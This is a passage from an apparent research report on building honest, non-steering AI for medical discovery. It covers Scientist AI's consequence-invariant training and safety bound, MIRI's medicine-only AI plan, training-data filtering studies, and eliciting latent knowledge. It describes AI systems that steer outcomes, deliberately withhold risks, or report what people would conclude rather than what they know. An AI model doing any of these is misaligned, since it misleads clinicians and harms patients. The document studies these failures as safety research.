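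| Rewarding advice when the patients who follow it recover | No | The reward depends on what the advice causes |
| Releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts prove more accurate | No | A version can win by changing events |
| Choosing between versions by their fit to a fixed set of old records | Yes | Neither version can change the records |
| Training the Predictor to estimate what a drug would do if hospitals adopted it | Yes | The score depends on the estimate, not on whether the result is good |
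| Withholding a finished answer that would probably cause harm | Yes | The Scaffold decides this after training, by an explicit rule |
| Adding this year's trial results to the records for next year's training | Yes | They enter a new run as ordinary evidence |

The first two rows exclude much of what AI companies now do to make models helpful. The third excludes improving a forecaster by testing it on real events, which most engineers would consider good practice. Developers would instead have to test versions on past events that the system has not seen.

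The last row still allows a slow feedback loop. If this year's forecast drives away a trial's funders and the trial fails, next year's records will include both the forecast and the failure. The next Predictor gets no reward for the failure, but it learns from data that its predecessor influenced. Managers could also reintroduce selection. If a laboratory dropped one version because hospitals complained about its gloomy forecasts and went back to a more cheerful one, it would be choosing a Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, even if the training code followed the rule perfectly.

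Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical definition. They swap the labels on possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, as if every future coin that would have landed heads landed tails. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

Their example is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it moves. A Predictor that meets the same condition can't push the counter towards +10 from every position, because any pull towards +10 on one side of zero has to match an equal pull towards −10 on the other. The condition still allows it to push the counter back to zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

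The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they have not analysed. Medicine probably offers few useful ones. Recovery and death have different causes, probabilities and effects, so nobody can swap their labels and leave everything else unchanged. For medical questions, most of the protection probably comes from the plain rule against rewarding consequences. How closely that rule matches the mathematical version is still an open problem.

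### The safety bound

Even without a reward for steering people, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the paper as a formal safety case, and its main theorem concerns this accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the Guardrail on, raise the log-odds of the harmful event above a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem is

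chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

Both terms are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training error. Before training, when the networks are still random, some share of each band is dangerous. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest such share in any band. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

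Suppose, for illustration, that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, and the overall chance is an average across the bands, so it can't be higher. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

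The hard part is showing that both terms are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small because training is consequence-invariant. Without a signal towards harmful results, training could favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some other feature that it favours.

An appendix breaks the bound for a single band into four parts:

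dangerous share ≤ exp(*K* + *K*<sub>μ</sub> + log *N* − *d*Ψ).

*K* measures how strongly features visible to training could single out dangerous Predictors, and *K*<sub>μ</sub> measures how much the random starting point favours them. *N* is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm, and *d*Ψ measures how rare those patterns are among all the ways a Predictor can be wrong. With invented values of 10, 5, 20 and 100, the exponent is −65 and the share is about 6 in 10²⁹. If *d*Ψ were 30 instead, the exponent would be +5 and the bound would be useless.

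Bengio and colleagues expect *d*Ψ to be far larger than the other terms, because *d* is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer. But they concede that Ψ could collapse if the harmful errors hardly affected the training score. Errors about late side effects might fit this description, because few records cover patients for fifteen years. As part of their remedy, they require that training always give a minimum weight to questions about harm.

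They also suggest a way to prove the argument wrong. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by training error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because a few hundred training runs are too few to detect a share as small as one in a million.

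### Why one bad answer is enough to defeat the bound

*R*<sub>shell</sub> can be tiny only if the harm requires many errors that fit together. The paper illustrates this with a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

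0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. But the figure depends almost entirely on assuming independence. If one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of reply never hurts anyone, led to all 10,000 errors, the share could be closer to one in 100. They accept that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but argue that it would usually conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right.

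In medicine, a single wrong answer can cause serious harm. Suppose one Predictor in 100 understates a molecule's risk of causing cancer after fifteen years, and no trial runs long enough to correct the error. Then *R*<sub>shell</sub> is at least 0.01 for that harm, and if training could multiply the share of such Predictors by ten, the bound would allow a 10% chance of a dangerous one. The theorem is more useful against a system that steers the Chagas team through a year of daily advice, because each of some 250 answers would have to advance the same hidden goal. The theorem therefore gives much more support to the premise that the system has no stake in the outcome than to trusting any particular answer.

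The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail. This result does not use either term of the bound, but it applies only in the limit and gives no assurance about a Predictor that developers stop training early, as they always must.

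### What an honest posterior can miss

Both results measure safety against the posterior, not the real world. If a molecule damages the liver but the data contain no evidence of this, the posterior will assign little risk to it, and so will a perfectly honest Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their guarantee and leave open whether the available data would be enough to identify the relevant hazards. They also exclude deliberate misuse and have not shown that several safe Predictors would remain safe when they interact.

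The paper also sets out what the first stage of the design, sorting claims from facts, must achieve but provides no finished method. Biomedical papers contain many borderline cases. A published table of blood pressures is a set of measurements, but it is also a claim by the researchers that they took them, and a few researchers may have made theirs up. If the sorting software files a fabricated table as fact, the Predictor will treat it as certain. Filing everything as a claim is safer but leaves fewer facts for judging who is reliable. Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare and recommend abstaining when the data look doubtful.

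Another gap is that the network may learn things it can't put into words. It might detect a pattern in molecular structures that predicts heart trouble but that the Explainer can't express in a sentence. Bengio accepts in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the design does not fully solve this problem of latent knowledge. He thinks the system may leave out things it knows, but that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 paper adds that a harmful hidden process would still have to produce a pattern of wrong answers, which the bound is meant to make unlikely. But the system can leave out a medical fact without producing such a pattern.

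### Objections to the design

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 plan, argues that the system would be unsafe even if it worked. Someone who asked how to cure cancer might get a list of steps that included building an agent to do it. This risk is less direct in the 2026 design, because the Predictor gives probabilities for statements and doesn't write plans. But if the Scaffold generated plans and ranked them by their chance of success, a plan that began with building an agent might well rank first. People would at least see that step before carrying it out, unless it was hidden in code or in a plan too long to follow.

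The post also argues that a system must either act or make assumptions to learn what causes what. Patients who take drug A may have healthier hearts because the drug works or because richer patients can afford it, and any number of such records could fit both explanations. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. Another answered that a system relying on these would only be indexing human knowledge.

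The objection is easier to answer in medicine, because people have already run many of the experiments. In a randomised trial, doctors assign the drug by chance, so wealth can't explain the difference between the groups, and a system can learn from the result without having run the trial. The objection is stronger for a disease on which nobody has run the right experiment. The system could propose one, but it would have to wait for people to carry it out.

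The post's third complaint is that laboratories that let their AI explore would always be ahead. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems because it is trained to understand what is true. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if that were so. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies competing to survive focus entirely on small changes to their current approach. The 2026 paper argues that the design need not lose any of a language model's predictive ability, but calls this an engineering requirement that it has not tested.

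Another objection in the post is that developers probably couldn't avoid human data, which might teach the system to play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues would use human data but record it as things people said, so the Predictor would treat a villain's speech as evidence about villains. They also don't intend to start from an existing language model. But sorting billions of documents would require software that understands them, and for now the obvious candidate is a language model. Its misreadings could end up in the Predictor's training data.

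### What LawZero has built

LawZero's published case in the summer of 2026 rested mainly on theory. The July paper lists the main empirical work as still to come, including tests of whether the Predictor distinguishes a fact from a claim in unfamiliar fields, and estimates of *R*<sub>shell</sub> for specific dangers. It suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on sorted data and comparing its safety and reasoning with the original. This would be cheaper than training from scratch, but the result would not be the system the theorem describes.

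In April, Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, more researchers and more computing power. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

He also described plans that go beyond answering questions. The first product would be a guardrail for other companies' agents, estimating the harm an action might do before the agent takes it. The next would be an agent built from the Predictor. Software could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and then take the best one. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can show such an agent to be safe, but the July paper's guarantee does not cover agents built on the Predictor. A hospital that wanted an answer-only system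 would therefore have to check whether it was buying the Predictor alone or an agent built from it.

According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Training a full-scale competitor to the leading models would cost billions.

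## Training an AI on medicine alone

Scientist AI would learn about everything, including how people deceive each other, and its designers rely on the training method to keep it from steering anyone. Another way to make an answer-only AI safer is to limit what it knows. A system that has never learned that people exist would have difficulty manipulating them. MIRI worked out a version of this idea in its September 2025 note on medicine but advised against trying it.

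### MIRI's plan

In the note's scenario, governments have banned advanced AI development everywhere except at one international centre, which has orders to do as much good as possible and to stop at the first warning sign. MIRI mainly advises the centre to shut down, but also describes what it would attempt if it had to run the project, with unlimited time and complete control.

A weak AI would first read medical papers and translate their ideas and facts into a special-purpose language. Researchers would then train a second AI on these facts alone, so that it learned nothing about the wider world, human psychology or how to reprogram itself. They would gradually make the second AI more capable, and abandon the project at the first warning sign.

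Suppose a paper on Chagas disease reports that a reviewer asked for a larger experiment, so the researchers gave their compound to 20 infected mice and cleared the parasite from 14. The weak AI would keep the compound, dose, species and result, and leave out the reviewer and the researchers. MIRI would not train the second AI on the papers themselves, because they mention the outside world and contain enough detail to reveal a lot about their authors' psychology.

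MIRI would stop very early, at the kind of warning sign that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024, already showed routinely. It would also forbid the usual response of trying one change after another until the sign disappears, because developers who do this seldom learn what caused the problem and end up keeping whichever version hides it best.

The plan depends on a guess that some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine does. MIRI's list of such subjects includes programming, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory (for reasoning about conflicts) and decision theory (for reasoning about one's own goals). Today's language models learn all of them. An AI could use psychology to manipulate its users and AI research to improve itself, but the chemistry of a parasite's enzyme wouldn't help it do either. MIRI thinks a project that avoided these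 subjects could "maybe" find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning sign.

### Why MIRI still advises against it

"The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," MIRI writes, and an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually start to reason about that world. In the record of a clinical trial, for example, half the patients receive a pill with no active ingredient, and nothing about their bodies explains which half. An AI looking for an explanation might infer that somebody handed out the pills at random to make a comparison. It would then have evidence that experimenters exist, though nobody had told it about them.

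MIRI's other reason is that it would trust very few people, about ten at most, to run the project. It says most people who go into the field are far too optimistic and would carry on after a warning sign.

MIRI is just as frank that it does not expect its own plan to work in practice. It only declines to rule out that someone could make such a project "merely extremely dangerous" instead of almost certain to kill everyone if it succeeded, and even then only with MIRI's favourite researchers in charge. MIRI adds that governments on a smart planet would not base policy on its word for this.

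Removing people from the data would also make the AI worse at medicine. Scientist AI keeps a record of who made each claim, so it can discount a manufacturer's press release. MIRI's second AI would receive only the findings, and the weak AI would have to decide which ones to pass on. That decision matters a great deal because so many biomedical findings fail to replicate. Making it well requires some understanding of money, careers and fraud, which a weak AI may lack. Some medical facts are also facts about behaviour. A pain score depends on what a patient chooses to report, and a good drug can fail because people stop taking it.

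### Narrow systems in use today

Some biomedical AI systems already work without any information about how people think or behave. The best known are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and the systems that followed it.

| System | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | The sequence of amino acids in a protein | The protein's three-dimensional shape, with a confidence score for each part |
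| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | A set of molecules, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA and small drug molecules | The shape they form together |
| IsoDDE (2026) | A protein and a possible drug | How they fit together and how tightly they bind |
| TxGNN (2024) | A disease | A ranking of existing drugs that might treat it, and of drugs that might make it worse |

AlphaFold 2 has become an everyday tool, which Fortune (2025) compares to the microscope and the pipette. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that papers linked to it were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and that researchers who used it were 9.3% more likely to publish work related to disease. Strong laboratories tend to adopt new tools early, which may explain part of these differences. A citation in a clinical article also does not show that the research is close to producing a treatment.

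Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, built IsoDDE to design drugs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that knowing how tightly a molecule binds helps chemists decide which candidates are worth making. The company reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest protein-drug combinations, but The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated this. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding in November 2026, it had promising preclinical results and was still preparing its first drugs for human trials.

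Huang, Zitnik and colleagues (2024) trained TxGNN to find new uses for existing drugs, using a large network of known links between drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. It ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases, including many with no treatment, and shows the chain of links behind each suggestion. Many of its suggestions matched drugs that doctors in a large hospital system had already prescribed outside their approved uses. These matches are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a trial and can't confirm the most valuable suggestions, those no doctor has tried.

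None of these systems has yet produced an approved drug. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the AI-designed drug closest to full US approval as of October 2026 was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-designed is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

Hardly anyone worries that AlphaFold will deceive its users. Its training compares predicted shapes with laboratory measurements and doesn't use chemists' reactions to its answers. It has no information about who will read an answer or how they will use it. It does make mistakes, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a definite shape for part of a protein that has none, but these mistakes serve no purpose and an experiment can expose them. According to Stanford HAI, the main concern about narrow biomedical models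 is that people will misuse them.

AlphaFold meets the candour premise almost trivially. If the Chagas team asks for the shape of an enzyme, the answer won't include a warning that a drug against it might disturb the heart, but AlphaFold has no information about hearts to withhold. The team has to find out about that risk some other way.

### Removing subjects from training data

MIRI's plan goes beyond these systems because its second AI would understand medicine in general while remaining ignorant of nearby subjects. Experiments on language models give some idea of how well developers can enforce this ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training text could prevent models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from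 scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which amounted to about 8% of the main training set.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

| Test | Ordinary text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|
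| Stand-in biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Stand-in biology, without seeing the options side by side | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing on the harder biology test. On the multiple-choice test, it kept more than half of the ordinary model's lead over guessing, though some of that may come from general tricks for answering such questions. It scored less than two points lower on general knowledge. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. Earlier methods, which teach a model the subject and then try to suppress it, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

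However, when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This is a problem for MIRI's plan because users would also supply information. If the Chagas team pasted in its laboratory notebook, the second AI would learn about the team, its plans and its deadlines. The weak AI would therefore have to translate the questions as well as the papers, and the second AI might still infer from a translated question that somebody is asking.

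*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes the reverse of MIRI's case: removing medicine from the training data while trying to keep everything else. The filter removed individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on questions from medical exams, lost a little ability in biology, and lost none in more distant subjects.

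The filter became more effective as the models grew, which supports the plan. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

Filters will always miss some of the documents they target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that catches 98% of its target documents, but more than half of what it removes is harmless. If it removed 8% of a collection of 100 million documents, it would discard about 4.5 million harmless ones and still miss roughly 70,000 targets. MIRI's method should let in less unwanted material because it starts from nothing and adds selected facts, so a single error admits one statement instead of a whole document.

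Both experiments removed a scientific subject, but a tendency to deceive may be harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. MIRI's plan would address deception indirectly, by withholding what an AI would need to know about people to deceive them.

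The models were also far too weak to test MIRI's main worry, that a very capable AI would infer what its developers had left out. The experiments measured whether models could produce facts that were missing from their training data, and GPT-2 learned its French from text that was in its training data. Neither experiment tested the kind of reasoning needed to infer from the pattern of pills in a trial that experimenters exist.

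### How far narrow systems can go

Optimists can argue that people can supply the general reasoning a cure needs. The Chagas team could use AlphaFold to find the enzyme's shape, a second model to rank molecules that might block it, and a third to predict which of those molecules would disturb the heart. The third model would have good data to learn from, because many drugs that disturb the heart block the same channel in heart cells, and laboratories have measured this effect for thousands of compounds. The scientists would choose the questions and put the answers together. Drexler's bounded services would divide the work in much the same way, and Javorsky thinks targeted tools like these deserve more of the money.

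This approach is weakest where nobody knows which question to ask. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that Verge Genomics had identified with AI did not get past an early trial. One failure shows little, but a simple calculation shows why the choice of target matters. If only 35% of the targets that companies pick drove the disease, even perfect molecules could raise the Phase II pass rate from today's 28% to at most 35%. Choosing better targets means combining weak evidence from genetics, patients' histories and failed trials, and MIRI expects general intelligence to help with problems like this.

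Barnett and colleagues are even more pessimistic. They point out that no amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because the machine needs superconducting magnets, liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers. They conclude that general AI agents working throughout the economy will do more for medicine than specialised medical AI. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments for such agents, so it stands to gain if people agree.

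The scanner shows that medicine depends on other industries, but a single AI may not need to understand them all. People built those industries separately, mostly for other reasons, and then put the parts together. The scanner is a harder example for MIRI's plan. An AI that knew only medicine could hardly have proposed a machine that came out of nuclear physics. MIRI would let its AI learn physics, but the scanner also depends on computing, which is one of the subjects MIRI would exclude.

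So far, narrow systems have done best on questions that a fixed set of measurements can settle, such as the shape of a protein or the strength of a bond. They have done less to explain why people get sick, and companies are already adding more general systems to help with that. Isomorphic Labs now combines its simulation models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". Adding agents doesn't make the simulation models more likely to deceive anyone, but if the agents decide which simulations to run and which results to show the chemists, the chemists have to trust the agents as well.

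## What honest and complete answers require

A system that knows only the shapes of proteins has little to leave out of its answers. One that understands disease well enough to find a cure will know a great deal that its users don't, so they depend on it to give honest and complete answers. An honest answer gives the system's best estimate, even if that estimate is wrong, and a complete one includes anything the system knows that would change the user's decision.

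Completeness is harder to define because it depends on who is asking and what she has to decide. A chemist deciding whether to make a molecule needs to know that it explodes when dry, while a patient deciding whether to swallow it needs to know that it could harm her heart. The definition also has to account for the combined effect of omitted facts. Suppose the Chagas team would drop any molecule with more than a 3% risk of serious harm, and the system leaves out ten separate risks of 0.5% each. None would change the decision alone, but together they come to about 5%. Finally, a complete answer has to put the facts where the reader will find them, since a busy director may never reach page 212 of a report.

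### Five ways to fail

Suppose the Chagas molecule would cause dangerous heart rhythms in 6% of patients whose hearts the parasite has damaged, but in fewer than 0.1% of healthy people. Suppose also that the system's internal estimates match these figures. The team could still fail to learn of the danger in five ways.

| Failure | The team's question | The system's answer | Why the answer leaves out the danger |
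|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | How often will it disturb our patients' heart rhythm? | In fewer than 0.1% of them | The answer contradicts the system's own estimate |
| True but misleading statement | How often will it disturb our patients' heart rhythm? | In healthy people, less than 0.1% of the time | The patients are not healthy |
| Silence | Does it block the parasite's enzyme? | Yes, strongly | The system answers only what people ask |
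| Deliberate withholding | Does it block the parasite's enzyme? | Yes, strongly | The team might drop the drug if it knew |
| Knowledge without words | What harm could it do? | A list that omits the heart | Nothing links the internal estimate to the system's language |

Only the false statement is dishonest by the definition above. The misleading one is incomplete, because it reports the system's real estimate only for healthy people. If the system's estimate for patients had been 0.1%, the answer in the top row would have been honest, but just as many patients would have been harmed. Preventing that kind of error would require better evidence, since the system is already being honest.

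The system may leave out a risk because nobody asked about it or because it is deliberately withholding it, and the team can't tell which from one answer. If the system is simply keeping to the question, the team can ask what else would change its decision and will hear about the heart risk. If the system left out the risk to keep the project going, the same follow-up question will probably produce a false statement. Training that happened to reward such omissions could cause this without a conscious plan. Withholding can also be open, as when Scientist AI's guardrail blocks an answer, and then the team at least knows that something is missing.

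Follow-up questions don't help when the system can't put what it has learned into words. A doctor may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why, but she can at least say she is worried, which a system might not be able to do.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) stated this problem precisely in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve a plan if the predicted video looks good. A complicated plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that video correctly, the AI would need some internal representation of the theft. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it represents.

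In medicine, the tests in a clinical trial take the place of the camera. Suppose a predictor uses a molecule's structure and a patient's records to correctly forecast every blood test, scan and biopsy for the next two years. One molecule slowly damages the bone marrow and causes leukaemia after fifteen years. No test measures the damage, but in the second year the damage slightly lowers the count of one kind of white blood cell, which doctors take as a sign that the patient's infection is clearing. The predictor can forecast the lower count because something in its calculations tracks the damage.

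That small trace in the blood matters because, if the damage affected nothing that anyone measured, nothing in training would have led the predictor to represent it, and there would be no knowledge to elicit. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their informal criteria is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact and the AI predicts better because of it.

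The developers now add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They can train it only on questions whose answers people already know, so they use old drugs with well-understood harms. Training could produce either of two very different reporters. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, which finds the quantity that tracks marrow damage and puts it into words. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a doctor would conclude from the predicted test results and reports that.

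Suppose the training set has 1,000 old drugs and doctors have judged every one correctly. Both reporters give the same answers and score 1,000. They differ only on the new molecule, where the direct translator reports marrow damage and the human simulator reports that the patient is doing well. Worse, if the doctors misjudged ten of the old drugs, the human simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990.

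The human simulator has no stake in the outcome. It would answer that the molecule is safe whether or not anybody planned to use it. A system can therefore fully satisfy the no-stake premise and still not be candid.

Ordinary language models have a related weakness. *Article Review*, a LessWrong post, points out that a model trained to produce likely text will deny something it knows if the denial is the more likely text. In the extreme case, it would say in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish.

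As with Scientist AI, searching through many candidates would multiply the failures, but here they could occur even if every prediction were correct. Suppose one candidate in 100 is safe and the tests miss 5% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 safe molecules and 495 harmful ones would pass, so about five out of six molecules that passed would hurt people.

The team could avoid this by asking an honest reporter whether the molecule will harm patients in a way the tests miss. A plain yes would be enough to stop the project, even if nobody understood how the marrow damage leads to leukaemia.

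### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues worked through possible solutions as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation in which that method would produce the human simulator. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, because the researchers wanted a method that would work however the AI turned out to reason internally.

Several proposals improve the training data. In medicine, for example, a toxicologist could secretly add a poison to a tissue sample and record the correct answer. A reporter that imitates an ordinary doctor would get these cases wrong, so training would move away from it. But training might then produce a reporter that imitates the best possible doctor, who checks for every poison a toxicologist could think of. That reporter would answer every training case correctly and still miss a kind of harm that no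 person understands.

AI assistants could help people understand more kinds of harm, but training a network may uncover patterns with far less effort than research needs to explain them. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and think the second might well take much more compute to train. In that case, the predictor's output would always draw on some facts its examiners didn't know. People could instead adopt whichever model of the body predicts best, without waiting for an explanation. But that model might have no part that corresponds to "cancer" or "pain", so people could use it to forecast test results and still be unable to say whether the patient was ill.

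Another group of proposals leaves the data alone and penalises the human simulator for how it works.

| What training penalises | Why this should favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of a doctor's reasoning, and the translator only a kind of dictionary | If the predictor reasons about billions of molecules, the dictionary may be longer than the model of the doctor |
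| Computing time | The translator can look up what the predictor has already calculated | A doctor's reasoning about the training cases may be quick to imitate |
| Reliance on late steps of the calculation | The predictor works out the marrow damage before the blood count that it affects | The predictor may establish early on that the trial will end before doctors notice anything |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the predicted test results, so it would work with almost any predictor | The simulator could check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense with all the others |
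| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator reports damage in a patient with visible signs and denies it in a nearly identical patient without them | The reporter could learn a false account that is consistent across patients |

Christiano and colleagues considered some of these counterexamples weak, especially those against penalising computing time and inconsistency. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. A counterexample also doesn't show that a method would usually fail. The predictor has already detected the marrow damage, so training might most naturally produce a reporter that puts the result into words. But developers couldn't confirm this from training scores, because both reporters get the same scores.

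*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on answers judged to different standards and telling it how strong the oversight was for each one. For the Chagas drug, a student with a press release might judge some answers, a cardiologist with heart scans others, and a pathologist with tissue samples the rest. At deployment, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model is meant to learn how good answers change as the judge sees more, and to extend that pattern to a judge who sees everything.

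The method relies on the model having knowledge that it doesn't yet express, and there is some evidence for this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites two studies from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and Burns and colleagues found patterns in a model's internal activity that track truth, without using statements labeled true or false. However, the human simulator could persist through this training too, because "what an extremely well-informed doctor would conclude" fits the student, the cardiologist and the pathologist just as well as "what is true" does. The two give different answers only about harms that even the pathologist knows nothing about, which are the most important ones for the method to reveal.

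Scientist AI avoids part of the problem by estimating whether statements are true instead of learning which answers people approve of, but it may still lack the terms to describe the marrow damage.

### Advice from someone with a preference

The human simulator misleads people without preferring any outcome. Economists have studied advisers who do have a preference, and can say exactly how much of their advice a sensible listener should believe. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

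Suppose the Chagas team has to decide what share of patients should get the drug, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The system knows the right share, *t*, while the team considers every value equally likely. The team wants to treat exactly *t*, but the system prefers *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the share the team chooses and the share that side prefers. The team knows *b* but can't check *t*, and lying doesn't itself add to the system's loss.

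With *b* = 0.05, the system does best when the team treats five more patients in every hundred than it should. If the team believed exact reports, the system would report 0.35 when the right share was 0.30. But the team knows about the bias and would subtract 0.05, so the system would exaggerate more, and the reports would soon lose their meaning.

The system can still convey some information by reporting only a range. The team then treats the share at the midpoint of that range. For this to be stable, a system whose *t* falls exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting the lower and the higher one. Otherwise, it would report the wrong range for values close to the border. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

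Here 4*b* is 0.2, so three ranges have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. The lengths must add up to 1, so *x* is about 0.133 and the cuts are at about 0.133 and 0.467.

| Report | The right share is between | The team treats |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

At the upper cut, for example, the system's ideal is 0.467 + 0.05 = 0.517, which is equally far from 0.300 and 0.733. Four ranges wouldn't fit, because even with *x* at zero their lengths would add up to 1.2. The low range is the narrowest because the system has no reason to understate *t*, so the team can trust a fairly precise low report. A high report serves the system's preference, so the team can believe it only if it is vague.

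In general, the largest possible number of ranges is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, also gives a formula for the team's average squared error:

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The last column of the next table is the square root of this, which is roughly how far the team's decision typically falls from the right share.

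| Bias (*b*) | Most ranges possible | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the single range covers the whole scale, so the system can't give a credible answer and the team does no better than if it had never asked. Small biases also cause disproportionately large errors. For example, a system biased toward treating one more patient in a hundred causes a typical error of six in a hundred.

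The bias doesn't even help the system. A team that interprets the reports correctly treats the right share on average, so the bias only destroys information. If the system could commit to exact reports, the team would make no errors, and the system's expected loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

These figures are for the most informative stable outcome. There is always another stable outcome in which the team ignores everything the system reports, so the system has no reason to report anything meaningful. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed that the theorem is correct.

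The team may not even know whether the system is biased. Jiang describes a 2003 study by Morgan and Stocken in which investors can't tell whether a stock analyst shares their interests. The analyst can credibly deliver bad news but not good news. Likewise, the Chagas team could believe a warning from a system that might favour the drug, but it would have less reason to believe a reassurance, which it would be relying on if it went ahead with the drug.

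### When silence gives the answer away

A year before Crawford and Sobel's paper, the economists Grossman and Milgrom reached a much more hopeful conclusion using one different assumption. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, the advisers in their models can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify every claim.

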